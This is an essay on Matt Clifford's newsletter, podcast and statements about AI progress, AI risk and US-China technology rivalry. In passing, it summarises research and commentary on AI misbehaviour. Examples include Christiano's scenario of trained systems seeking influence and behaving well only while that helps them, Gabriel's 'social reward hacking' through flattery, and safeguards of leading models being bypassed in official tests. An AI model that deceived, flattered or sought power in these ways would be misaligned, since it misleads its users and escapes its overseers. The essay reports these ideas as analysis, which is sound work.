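# Matt Clifford's writing and talks on technology, AI and geopolitics

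## The newsletter, the podcast and their author

Matt Clifford is a British entrepreneur who has written and spoken publicly since 2018 about how technology affects politics. He and Alice Bentinck co-founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), a firm that picks people who have no company yet, helps them find a co-founder and invests in what they start. In 2022 he became founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British state. According to his website, he led preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative, then wrote an AI action plan for Keir Starmer's government and advised Starmer on AI until summer 2025. He has worked at the AI developer Anthropic since September 2026 and gave up the ARIA chair that month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria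 chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

Clifford's most sustained public writing is his free newsletter, *Thoughts in Between* (TiB), first called *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. Its index lists 226 numbered issues, from 13 February 2018 to 18 December 2022. He wrote it at weekends, and until July 2022 it came out almost every Tuesday, with two weeks off at Christmas. In his reviews of the year, he counted 44 issues and 35,000 words for 2018 (issue 45) and 49 issues and 40,000 words for 2019 (*TiB 95*), or about 800 words an issue.

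The newsletter's readership is harder to establish. In the standard header, as in *TiB 206* (2022), Clifford claimed "thousands of entrepreneurs, investors, policy makers, politicians and others" as readers. In *TiB 145*, Clifford (2020) said that readership had more than doubled that year. In *TiB 196*, Clifford (2021) called it "a very small newsletter in the scheme of things" whose readers made up in quality for what they lacked in number. He gave no subscriber figure in these issues, so the claim about politicians rests on his word.

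A typical issue had three short segments, each based on an article, paper or thread by someone else, followed by five "quick links" with a line of comment on each. Single-topic issues were rare. When Clifford devoted *TiB 150* to one essay in February 2021, he said he had done so only once before. He did it again a month later in *TiB 154*, which reproduced remarks he had made to a group of policymakers about technology in Britain and Germany.

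### Reading an issue

Clifford already used the method in issue 1 of *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, which opened with a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen on which jobs are easy to automate and which are hard, with trucking as the main case. Cowen argued that workers have a lot of tacit knowledge, meaning things they know how to do but could not write down as instructions, so a driver's job is harder to automate than a list of its tasks would suggest. Clifford credited the thought to the tradition of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals. He then suggested that, if tacit knowledge is hard to extract, there might be room for startups that recruit workers as partners and make them more capable instead of trying to replace them. He phrased this as "I wonder if" and conceded that somebody would first have to solve "lots of incentive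 problems".

So the short paragraph contains two claims. Cowen asserted the first. Clifford tentatively suggested the second, without working out what the incentive problems were or how a firm would get round them. Anyone who quotes the archive has to distinguish Clifford's claims from other people's. The titles don't help, because they name a subject without showing what Clifford thought of it. TiB 193, for example, advertised both "the bear case on China" and "the bear case on the US". A quick link is even weaker evidence of his views. In Issue 1 he called a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, "superb", but he could praise the conversation without accepting any of its conclusions.

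He often distinguished his own view from the argument he was summarising. In TiB 206 he summarised a paper on the East India Company in which Swati Srivastava noted that sovereignty was once layered and divisible. He wondered whether that could return, then wrote that his "own view" was that states would remain dominant. Where he didn't state his view, it is safest to assume only that he found the argument interesting.

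The date of a quotation also matters, because Clifford changed his mind in print. In June 2018 Google said it would stop providing AI services to the US military after thousands of its employees had signed a petition. In issue 17 of *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, Clifford concluded from this that talent, as the scarce resource in technology, "plays a governance function" even in companies whose shareholders have little control. He returned to the idea several times. He then read Jade Leung's doctoral thesis on earlier general-purpose technologies and the struggles over them between governments, companies and researchers. Leung found that researchers hold unusual power early on and lose it as the technology becomes strategically important and states take over. In January 2021 Clifford wrote that her work had made him rethink the political power of AI talent, so a 2018 quotation on the subject,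 used alone, would misstate his view by then.

His job also shaped what he added. The idea he attached to Cowen's post was for startups. In *TiB 146*, after an item on where India's top school-leavers end up, he called redirecting ambitious people towards things like founding companies "one of the most underrated sources of leverage in the world", and this is how EF makes its money. He was open about the connection, and when he announced in *TiB 221* that EF had raised $158m, he said he tried to avoid too much "day job self-promotion". He may well have built the firm because he held this view, but he still had a commercial interest when he wrote about the value of entrepreneurs, which he mostly did not have when he wrote about semiconductors or Chinese politics.

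### What he wrote about, and when

The index is little use for the first two years because nearly all the titles before October 2019 are just issue numbers. For his annual reviews, however, Clifford tagged every segment by topic and listed the issues in which each topic came up. In 2018 AI came up most often, in 21 of 44 issues, ahead of geopolitics (19) and China (17). In 2019 "post-2016 politics" and the culture war came first with 23 of 49 issues, while AI came up in 20 and China in 16. Science was not in the top ten in either year.

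All titles from 2020 onward are descriptive, so their words can be counted. In the table, "AI" includes machine learning, GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area). "Science" includes scientists, scientific and metascience, the study of how research works and how to improve it. "Chips" includes semiconductors and "silicon geopolitics". One title can count in several rows.

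| Titles that name | 2020 (50 issues) | 2021 (51 issues) | 2022 (30 issues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 (24%) | 23 (45%) | 17 (57%) |
| Science | 8 (16%) | 6 (12%) | 10 (33%) |
| China | 7 (14%) | 7 (14%) | 2 (7%) |
| Chips | 0 | 6 (12%) | 1 (3%) |
| Trump, Brexit or elections | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Clifford tagged nearly half of his 2018 issues with AI, so the rise in the top row in 2021 looks more like a recovery than a new interest. Other news had taken up more space in 2020 (six of the seven issues between 25 February and 7 April that year have coronavirus in the title). Title counts also miss some of his writing on AI. TiB 206 has sanctions, semiconductors and sovereignty in its title, but its first segment is largely about what happens to a country whose companies run on AI models hosted by foreign cloud providers.

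The rise of science looks more like a real change of interest. Science was outside the top ten topics in 2018 and 2019 but reached a third of titles in 2022, the year he became chair of a science funder. Chips appeared suddenly, with six titles between March and October 2021. China's decline in the third-to-last row probably overstates the shift, because by then he was often writing about China under other headings, such as chips, sanctions or technological sovereignty (a country's freedom to decide how the technologies it depends on are built, supplied and used).

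Before electoral politics faded from the newsletter's titles, Clifford tried to explain why it had become so strange. TiB 150 appeared the week after small investors on Reddit had driven shares in GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, to absurd heights. In it, he sorted institutions by their effect on variance, the spread of possible outcomes. Bureaucracies, central banks and political parties that vet their candidates narrow it. They reward predictability, and for generations they gave ambitious people a fairly safe route to money and status. He argued that the internet widens variance because nobody needs permission, there is no limit to how far a person or a joke can travel, and attention goes to whatever surprises. As ambitious people choose startups and social media over the older institutions, the winners owe less to convention, which increases variance further. He saw no way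 back short of "severe repression". He wanted new stabilising institutions, a "Peace of Westphalia of the internet age", named after the treaties that ended Europe's Thirty Years' War in 1648.

Readers liked it more than anything else in the newsletter that year, according to TiB 196. The argument is suggestive but thin, and Clifford himself called the piece "a rather hurried draft". Its evidence is a set of vivid contrasts (Elon Musk with Pierpont Morgan, Donald Trump with every candidate before him), which cannot separate the effect of the internet from that of the financial crisis or anything else that changed in the same years. Clifford dated the weirdness to about 2015, when the web was already two decades old, and said little about the delay.

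Clifford had discussed one of the theory's supporting examples four weeks earlier, in TiB 146, where he summarised research on the decline of overlapping company boards. In 1974 more than 90 Americans sat on five or more public company boards, and by the time of the research nobody did. The researchers argued that this old elite had promoted moderation and that its disappearance had helped Trump. Clifford wrote that he didn't "quite buy the causal effect". In TiB 150 he calls overlapping boards "a classic" variance-dampening institution and doesn't repeat the doubt. He now used a finding he had reported with reservations to support his own theory, though he didn't flatly contradict himself, because he had moved the main cause to the internet.

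### The podcast

Clifford started a podcast of the same name in January 2021, because 800 words left little room to explore an idea. In the trailer, *Introducing the Thoughts in Between Podcast* (2021), he named the questions he had in mind: how AI will change geopolitics, what happens when superpowers decide they need their own capabilities in powerful technologies, and how to reverse scientific stagnation. He promised founders, investors, academics and journalists as guests.

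Apple's page for *Thoughts in Between* lists 40 episodes. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Thoughts in Between* shows that these are the trailer, one episode taken from an EF show, and 38 interviews, of which 26 date from 2021, 11 from 2022 and one from February 2023. The list may be incomplete, because Clifford said in TiB 146 that he had recorded a conversation with Leung as one of his first four, and no such episode appears.

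The first guest was Ian Hogarth, the investor who coined the phrase "AI nationalism" for the prospect of states competing over who can build and deploy AI. Jeffrey Ding discussed Chinese AI, Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* discussed Russia and later Ukraine, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind discussed whose values an AI system should follow. In August 2021, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should monitor how AI is used. Ilan Gur, who ran a fellowship for scientists who start companies, appeared that September and became ARIA's first chief executive the following year.

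The trailer emphasised AI and geopolitics, but only seven of the 38 interview titles name AI, and one of those came after 2021. Founders, talent and venture capital featured at least as much, and listeners seem to have preferred them. The most popular episode of 2021 was with Gena Gorlin, a psychologist who works with founders, and no episode with AI in the title appeared in the lists of listeners' favourites that Clifford published for 2021 and 2022. Several guests were Clifford's colleagues or business connections: Bentinck; Reid Hoffman, who sat on EF's board; and Allister Furey, a former EF employee in whose carbon-ratings company Clifford had a small stake. The episode notes disclose all three ties.

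### After July 2022

In *TiB 224*, on 19 July 2022, Clifford announced his appointment as part-time chair of ARIA. He was also staying on as full-time chief executive of EF, so he gave up the newsletter's weekly schedule. He had often written that the new agency could do great things "if executed well", and he now remarked that this was an easy caveat to throw in "as a weekend newsletter writer". He asked readers not to unsubscribe, as he would still send issues, though less regularly.

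The last two issues in the index are *TiB 225* and *TiB 226* (2022). Clifford used the first, in August, to launch *How to Be a Founder*, a book he had written with Bentinck, and to catch up on a month of metascience. The second was his review of the year. In it he described the newsletter as having been in "suspended animation" and regretted missing the chance to comment on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three weeks before. He also said he looked forward to being in touch in 2023. The archive therefore ends around the time ChatGPT set off general public interest in AI, and it contains no considered response from him to ChatGPT.

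His website lists no newer newsletter. Its writing page has the TiB archive, the book, older essays on startups and occasional articles for *Wired* and *City AM*. Since 2022 he has made his public arguments mostly by speaking or posting on X. He talked about the AI summit and China in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, answered written questions about his beliefs for the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, and discussed British growth for an hour and a quarter in a BBC podcast interview that Metacast lists as *Going for Growth* (2026). Clifford says his October 2025 speech on the same subject has had well over a million views. The journalist Iain Martin praised it as "so damn cheering" in *Make Britain rich again* (2025).

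That is a far bigger audience than a newsletter with readers in the thousands, but what Clifford says in interviews is harder to check. His remarks usually come with no source, whereas a TiB segment linked to the article it was about. For much of this period he also held public appointments, and from September 2026 a job at an AI company. Some habits of thought carried over from the newsletter. In Issue 1 he said that he was reading about the Reformation and kept noticing parallels with the upheavals of his own day. TiB 150 mentioned Westphalia and the printing press, and one topic of his ChinaTalk appearance was whether the world is ready for AI to bring social change on the scale of the Reformation.

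## What Clifford has said about AI progress and its dangers

### Disaster without Terminator

In 2019 much of the public argument about dangerous AI still centred on *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of machines far cleverer than people and with very different values. Critics called this scaremongering. In April that year, in *Issue #59*, Clifford recommended an essay that avoided this dispute, by Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value). Clifford headed the segment "AI risk without Terminator" and described Christiano's two scenarios as "fairly mundane".

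Christiano called the first scenario "going out with a whimper". Machine learning works best where somebody can measure success, so it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make people safer. Companies and governments that hand more decisions to such systems meet their targets but get less of what they wanted. Eventually people lose the ability to change society's course, even though nobody built a hostile machine. Christiano called the second scenario "going out with a bang". In Clifford's summary, society's growing reliance on machine learning makes it fragile, and it then suffers a sudden catastrophe.

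Clifford left out the most alarming part of the "bang", which is much closer to *Terminator* than his heading suggests. Christiano feared that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them get it. The catastrophe would come when something else goes wrong and many of these systems stop cooperating at once.

He praised the essay as "sober, measured" but did not say how likely he thought either scenario was. He seems to have valued it mainly because it let sensible people discuss the subject without embarrassment, as he more or less said later that year. In *TiB 89*, Clifford discussed the view of the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who expected superintelligence to arrive as a collection of tools with no goals of their own. Drexler thought these would be easier to control than Bostrom's agents, which pursue goals by choosing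 their own actions. Clifford thought perhaps the best reply came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had argued that people would turn their tools into agents because agents are more useful. He still welcomed Drexler's picture because it was "harder to parody than a paperclip maximiser", Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

This is an odd reason to prefer one account of a danger over another. If Gwern was right, the more respectable account was also less accurate. Developers have since built agents much as he predicted.

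### Taking a strange idea seriously

In *TiB 199*, from January 2022, Clifford argued that dismissing every weird idea had worked badly in recent years, but that embracing ideas because they are contrarian is no better. He wrote that the claim that superhuman AI threatens humanity "gets very weird, very quickly", yet was "plausibly one of the most important problems facing the world". He asked anyone who found this even remotely plausible to read the blogger Scott Alexander on a debate between Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Richard Ngo.

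Alexander explained the difficulty of alignment by comparing it to evolution, which led people to have children by making them want sex. Once people invented contraception, they could have sex without having children. Similarly, a system that learns to win chess games might acquire some other aim that happens to coincide with winning, and its makers might find out only when it becomes powerful enough to pursue that aim by other means. Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that alignment was very hard, but they disagreed about whether a superintelligent system without well-developed motives would be safe enough to help solve it, which was part of the same dispute over tools and agents.

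Clifford's argument is a good reason to read about a weird idea, but it is much less useful for deciding how much money or political effort to spend on one, because a great many other catastrophes are also "remotely plausible".

Clifford did give a rough forecast of when AGI might arrive. In April 2022 OpenAI demonstrated DALL-E, which turns written captions into images, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus brought forward their expected date for AGI by eight years in two weeks. In *TiB 210*, Clifford wrote that AGI within a decade was "far more likely than almost anyone in the 'normal' world believes", though with large error bars. He gave no percentage, so nobody can score the forecast properly. Since then, AI has mostly progressed faster than people expected, which is consistent with his view.

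In *TiB 219*, Clifford also argued that "we don't need AGI to have real AI risks". His example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google suspended in June 2022 after he claimed that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Clifford rejected the claim but found Lemoine's reaction plausible, because for almost all of history anything that could hold a conversation had a mind, and people would not stop assuming so within a few years. He expected many more such stories, and there have been. In *TiB 202*, he had asked whether large neural networks were conscious and answered "no... for now", and he thought it mattered a great deal morally whether such systems could suffer.

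In *TiB 213* that spring, Clifford discussed Ryan Fedasiuk's proposal in *Foreign Policy* that the US and China test military AI rigorously, set up a channel for crisis communications between their armed forces and keep AI out of nuclear command. He supported all three measures but called them a "low bar", because private companies appeared to have stronger AI than national security agencies and there were real risks outside the military. Clifford, who about a year later was advising a prime minister on AI, feared that too few politicians anywhere were able and willing to take AI safety seriously.

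### Whose values?

Meanwhile, alignment had become something companies could sell. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what users ask. For its successor, InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank alternative answers and used the rankings to train the model further, which made its answers more truthful and less toxic. In *TiB 200*, Clifford called this a promising step but saw that developers might redefine alignment as giving people answers they like. Following the computer scientist Scott Niekum, he wanted formal proof that a powerful model will or will not do certain things, which is much harder to achieve. His worry resembles Christiano's "whimper", since people's approval is easier to measure than what they need.

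Even with such proofs, someone would still have to decide what to prove. In the podcast episode *Iason Gabriel* (2022), Clifford discussed this with Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, for more than an hour and a half. Clifford wrote that people want AI to follow human values, but people in diverse societies disagree about what those values are.

Gabriel's answer draws on John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) dominates modern political philosophy. Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, or what they would believe. Nobody behind the veil can tilt the rules in their own favour, so even people who disagree about morality have reason to accept the result as fair. In the paper on value alignment that he and Clifford discussed, Gabriel argued that AI developers should look for principles that people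 with different moralities could all endorse, instead of looking for the one true morality. He considered three ways to find them. Developers could start from what moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights. They could ask what principles for AI people would choose from behind the veil. Or they could combine people's actual views through something like a vote.

Clifford had covered another of Gabriel's papers the previous year, in *TiB 190*. He picked out Rawls's idea that everyone should have a set of basic liberties, which Gabriel thought might have to include a right to privacy in a society full of AI. Clifford also explained the Difference Principle, which permits inequality only where it benefits the worst off. By that standard, which Gabriel admitted was exacting, an AI system that makes its owners rich is acceptable only if the poorest also end up better off than they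 would in a more equal society.

Clifford wrote that he was "not a Rawlsian" but thought the research important. He didn't say which principles he would use instead. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to Rawls, arguing that people behind the veil might well choose to maximise average welfare and risk being at the bottom. If so, Rawls's method turns the disagreement about values into one about what people would choose behind the veil.

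Researchers at DeepMind tried the voting approach on a small scale, in an experiment Clifford described in *TiB 223*. Each player began with some resources and chose how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule then divided it among the players, for example equally or in proportion to what each had paid in. The researchers trained an AI to design a rule that players would vote for. Its rule rewarded players for the share of their starting resources they had contributed, so a poor player who gave most of their resources did as well as a rich player who did the same. Anyone who gave less than half got almost nothing. Players preferred this rule to ones that humans had designed.

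Prompted by the researcher David Dalrymple, Clifford commented that winning votes may be the wrong goal. People can want things that are bad for them, and a system that learns only to supply what they want has "some dangerous failure modes". Gabriel has since worked on a similar problem. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, he uses the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an assistant trained to please its user resorts to flattery. He now treats alignment as a relationship between the AI, the user, the developer and society.

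### "Kill many humans"

On 5 June 2023 Clifford gave an interview to TalkTV that reached far more people than his newsletter. The week before, the heads of several AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Press Association's account of the interview, which appeared in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, contains four separate claims:

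- People could already use AI "to create new recipes for bio weapons or to launch large-scale cyber attacks".
- The models he expected in two years' time could bring threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans".
- Computers might become cleverer than people within two years, but that forecast was at the "bullish end of the spectrum".
- The chance that AI would wipe out humanity was "not zero".

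Clifford wanted global AI regulation and said that nobody yet knew how to control these models. According to Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor*, it kept him up at night that the builders of the most capable systems admitted they did not fully understand them. He was already interested in this problem when Anthropic launched in 2021, and in *TiB 167* he called its plan to build tools for understanding large models "promising".

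Several outlets combined his separate claims. Mugglehead's headline presented the timescale he had called bullish as his own prediction. Global told listeners in *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'* that AI could overtake human intelligence and kill many people within two years. Verdict wrote that society might have just two years "to save the world".

IET, the engineering institution, reported that Clifford then said the headlines did not reflect his views. He wrote on Twitter that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". His complaint is fair about Global's version but harder to defend against LBC's, McShane (2023), *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*. The LBC headline gave two years as the earliest date, and Clifford used both "kill many humans" and "two years' time" in the same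 sentence.

Verdict also reported that he put the chance of human extinction at "zero", but it almost certainly dropped the word "not". The Press Association quotes his whole answer, "I think it is not zero", while Verdict quotes a single word, and an answer of zero would make no sense from someone who had written TiB 199. Still, "not zero" is a very weak statement, since it fits one chance in a million as well as one in three.

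The two years covered by Clifford's forecast ended in June 2025. He had predicted what models could help somebody do, without predicting that anybody would do it, and his prediction about capability did well. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for its new model in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a comparable precaution in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* that July. Neither company said it had proof that a novice would succeed, so this support for his prediction is tentative.

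The evidence on cyber attacks supports the same conclusion. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* later reported, in its summary of an interview with the institute's chief scientist, that leading models increasingly outperform human experts in security-related fields. The institute had also got past the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, although this was becoming harder.

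Nobody has publicly linked AI to a biological or cyber attack that killed large numbers of people. Even with AI's help, a biological attack takes materials, laboratory skill and somebody who wants to carry it out, and a cyber attack kills people only if it disables something like a hospital or a power grid. The absence of such an attack doesn't refute Clifford, because if the yearly risk were small but serious, a few years would usually pass without one.

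Clifford's least secure claim was about what AI could already do in 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan imaginary attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. So Clifford was probably premature about what AI could do in biology "today", but roughly right about what would follow.

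### The Reformation and planning by scenario

In March 2024 Clifford made a broader argument from history to ChinaTalk. Westerners too young to remember the Berlin Wall, he said, assume that change will be slow and steady, or won't happen. His counterexample was the Reformation, when people's whole world fell apart in ways he called "completely unpredictable". New technology and the spread of new ideas helped cause it, he argued, and both are at work now. He therefore could not see how anyone could confidently rule out change on that scale. If several very different futures each have a meaningful chance, he thought people should be "building somewhat" for each.

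He thought most people find this unnatural. Before the 2016 US election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance of winning, and when Trump won, people attacked Silver as if he had ruled it out. Clifford concluded that most people hear anything above 50% as a certainty. He also said he was "not a doomer on AI in the way that some people are" and did not find it very helpful to talk about "P(doom)", a person's single estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

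The Reformation cannot show how likely such a change is, because Clifford chose it for how much collapsed. A fair estimate would also have to count the many inventions that spread quickly without bringing down churches or kingdoms. The causes of past upheavals are often uncertain too. In TiB 89 he had written about the Late Bronze Age collapse, when a string of flourishing states in the eastern Mediterranean fell around 1200 BC, and noted that there was little consensus on why. His premises are also in some tension with his advice, because if the Reformation was completely unpredictable, a planner in 1500 would not have included it in a list of scenarios.

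The analogy also doesn't favour any particular policy. Someone who fully accepts it could want to halt AI development, or to speed it up to be on the winning side. Much depends on the missing number, the probability of disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs £1bn and would halve the damage from a £100bn disaster. If the disaster has a 5% chance, the safeguard is worth £2.5bn, well above its cost. At 0.5% it is worth only £250m, and the government should spend the money on something else.

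Clifford has a reasonable reply to part of this. He was arguing against people who put the chance at zero, and one good counterexample is enough to cast doubt on that view. Some preparations are also useful in many futures, including ones nobody has thought of. Better defences against epidemics and cyber attacks help whether or not AI is to blame, and he has worked on such defences through def/acc, a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. But for anything expensive or specific he still needs probabilities, since "meaningful" is itself a threshold. His objection to P(doom) makes most sense as an objection to using one number for many different disasters. On TalkTV he had distinguished extinction from attacks that kill many people, and the two call for different precautions.

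He has since interviewed people who expect very different futures. In January 2026 he and the former minister Rory Stewart interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about its dangers, for the podcast *The Rest Is Politics*. In *Will AI End Humanity?*, Campbell (2026) advertised the episode by asking whether to keep building AI if there is "even a 1% chance" that it could destroy us, which is very close to the P(doom) question. Ten days later The Rest Is Politics released *What If the AI Revolution Isn’t Real?* (2026), in which they talked to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about whether AI is just another slow-moving general technology.

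## US-China rivalry and the choices open to medium-sized democracies

### AI nationalism and its client states

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics. AI would transform economies and armed forces, and governments would respond by protecting their national champions and racing one another. Clifford called the essay "a must read" in issue 19 and was still recommending it years later. He was particularly interested in what would happen to countries outside the race. Those with no serious AI of their own might become "AI client states" of whichever superpower supplied them, and he thought Zimbabwe's deal with the Chinese AI company Cloudwalk was "the thin end of the wedge".

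Clifford's one "mild" disagreement with Hogarth was about British politics. Hogarth expected some governments to nationalise AI companies but doubted that a Labour government under Jeremy Corbyn would be interested. Clifford had heard otherwise from people close to the Labour leadership. He was gloomier than Hogarth about international cooperation, and pointed out that Hogarth's model, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control known as the Baruch Plan, had failed.

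By January 2021 Clifford sounded more hopeful. In the podcast episode *Ian Hogarth* (2021), he and Hogarth talked for two hours about AI and geopolitics, including how countries could avoid a "race to the bottom". In *TiB 147*, Clifford called Hogarth's idea of AI as a global public good, like Wikipedia, "particularly inspiring".

A year later, Clifford (2022) returned to the idea of client states in different terms. He had predicted in *TiB 92* that at least five of the 20 richest countries would see a region or city secede within 30 years. In *TiB 197*, he added that AI works against secession because it rewards scale. Small states could survive, but they would have to "pick a side". In 30 years, people might ask whose AI a country ran on, much as they asked during the Cold War whose nuclear umbrella it was under.

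The comparison with a nuclear umbrella makes the AI umbrella seem more dependable than it is. A protected country uses the AI product every day, whereas it never uses the nuclear weapons. The supplier's government can also withdraw one model for a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the alliance, while a nuclear protector can withdraw its weapons only by abandoning an ally.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, treats AI nationalism mainly as "arms race" rhetoric, in which one winner gets the best AI and dominates everyone else. This is a reasonable worry about Hogarth's prediction, since governments that believe they are in a race will behave as if they are. It is a weaker objection to the part Clifford cared about, because a country can depend on foreign AI even if the US and China have good relations.

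### The Ditchley speech

In September 2018 Clifford gave opening remarks on technology at a Ditchley Foundation conference about "democracy in crisis", and he printed an edited version as issue 32. He said that democracy was always in competition with other systems and that nobody should assume it would win. He then described four ways technology might favour its authoritarian rivals.

Clifford began with social media, which may polarise voters and lets politicians bypass the old gatekeepers. He thought this problem serious but probably temporary, like the disruption from earlier revolutions in communication. Facial recognition and China's social credit system worried him more, because they give autocrats new means of control. But he thought this danger was "perhaps self-limiting", since such tools might make a ruler safer at home without persuading anyone abroad. AI and genomics raised the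 possibility of arms races that democracies would find harder to win, because authoritarian governments can plan boldly, commandeer personal data and ignore ethical objections. He called that "a real concern" and wanted much more coordinated investment by the US and Europe. For the more remote danger that technology might destroy the foundations of democracy, for example if the rich could move their wealth into blockchains that no state could tax, he asked only that people start thinking about it.

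"Self-limiting" looks too optimistic. Clifford's own earlier example of Zimbabwe shows that a government can buy surveillance technology without admiring the country that makes it. His argument about data has also held up poorly. Large language models were trained mostly on text that anyone could collect from the web, and the scarce input turned out to be advanced chips, where the US and its allies were ahead.

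Clifford's optimism depended on democracies continuing to reinvent themselves and on the world's most talented people continuing to choose to live and work in them. The second condition, at least, can be measured. A year later, in issue 84, Clifford reported figures from the Georgetown researcher Remco Zwetsloot, who found that half of the US AI workforce and 70% of AI graduate students in the US were born abroad. The US, the strongest democracy in AI, therefore met the condition comfortably, but it was tightening its immigration policy at the time, which made the condition harder to keep meeting.

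### Makers, takers and public goods

TiB 154, from March 2021, contains Clifford's fullest answer for countries like Britain. Clifford argued that states have much more leverage if they make important technologies, or host the companies that do, than if they get them from others. Technology was splitting into American and Chinese spheres, so most states faced a "trilemma": use the American version, use the Chinese version or create their own. Machines were also starting to make decisions in war, finance and healthcare that would embed somebody's values. Clifford therefore argued that Britain and Germany should build some of the missing technologies and release them as global public goods, which would spread liberal-democratic values and give both countries soft power.

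The claim about makers is broadly right, but hosting a maker gives a country less than Clifford implied. In *TiB 134*, he wrote about a plan by Nvidia, the American chip company, to buy Arm, a British chip designer that already had a foreign owner. Nvidia gave up in 2022 after competition regulators, including Britain's, raised objections, so hosting Arm did give Britain a say. Hosting DeepMind gives Britain less power. Clifford told ChinaTalk that its presence in London gave British politicians access to its founder, Demis Hassabis, and his team. That helps ministers understand AI, but it does not let them decide who may use Google's models. Even hosting a monopoly may not give a country full control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government still kept them from China under American pressure.

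The internet has split into US and Chinese spheres, and chips are increasingly following. The split was less visible in the debate about AI's dangers. When Clifford went to Beijing before the Bletchley summit, he found the Beijing Academy of AI discussing much the same risks as Western safety researchers, including AI systems that replicate themselves. He thought the absence of a "splintered discourse" was notable.

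In his essay on sovereignty, Clifford answers the trilemma by saying that most of the West should usually use the American version. He contrasted this with the view of Emmanuel Macron, who wanted Europe to build more of its own. But the three options are compatible. A country can rent American models, run some of them in its own data centres and pay for research into whatever comes next. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) distinguishes sovereignty over present technology from sovereignty over future technology. This distinction makes better sense of Clifford's advice than the trilemma does. Britain could buy today's AI and concentrate on parts that nobody has built yet.

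A deeper problem with his conclusion is that makers of a technology have leverage because they can refuse to supply it, and nobody can refuse to supply a public good. Britain would therefore give up that leverage as soon as it gave the technology away. It might gain a gentler influence if other countries came to rely on British engineers and standards. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) gives the example of gov.uk, the British government's website, whose code many friendly governments have copied. That presumably earned Britain some goodwill, but it is hard to think of anything a foreign government has conceded because of it.

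Openness also weakens the part about values, because anyone who can download and modify a British AI system can train it to behave differently. Releasing a system as a public good is therefore a poor way to lock values into AI that other people run. Most users might keep the original settings, as most people do with software, but the governments Clifford worried about at Ditchley would not.

A better argument for public goods is that nobody could take them away from Britain either. On that view, they are insurance against other countries' leverage, and worth paying for even if they bring no influence. But Britain and Germany probably couldn't afford to build a leading AI model, and would have to choose smaller public goods, such as safety tests or scientific datasets. Volunteers write Wikipedia, but they can't supply the chips for a leading model. Clifford told ChinaTalk that a serious attempt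 to build AGI needed people who had trained such a model before and "a truly enormous balance sheet". The French company Mistral impressed him, but he doubted that it could compete with Google or Microsoft. He thought the United Arab Emirates might at least be buying the option of backing an attempt to build AGI.

### Sanctions, chips and the bear cases

Three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Clifford drew on the technology analyst Ben Thompson in TiB 206 to describe the sanctions as version 1.0 of AI nationalism. States used to worry about having their own nuclear weapons, but Russia now had to ask whether it needed its own business software. He predicted that every significant company would soon depend on large AI models running in the cloud, and asked whether they could still run them "if Amazon and Google cut you off". He had no sympathy for Putin, but he was troubled by how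 quickly people demanded ever greater escalation. He thought governments and companies were setting precedents for the use of power, and that people should judge a power by imagining a government they opposed using it.

In the same issue he explained why America's control of the chip supply chain is hard to use as leverage. Relaxing restrictions on China might persuade it not to help Russia, but would strengthen its technology and armed forces within a few years. Tightening them would give China more reason to build its own complete chip industry, after which the US would have lost its leverage. If anything, Clifford expected the US to threaten tighter controls. It did impose sweeping new ones that October, but because of China's military and AI ambitions, not Ukraine. By early 2024 he was telling ChinaTalk that Huawei's chips were less far behind than people had expected. That is some evidence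 that tighter controls help China's chip industry in the long run, although China had wanted chip independence anyway.

Clifford also warned against assuming that China would keep rising. In TiB 92, from November 2019, he cited the debts of state-owned companies, an ageing population (births had fallen by 12% in a year) and the writer Martin Gurri's argument that regimes that try to control all information stop finding out what is happening. Beijing had apparently expected to win that week's Hong Kong elections, but it lost.

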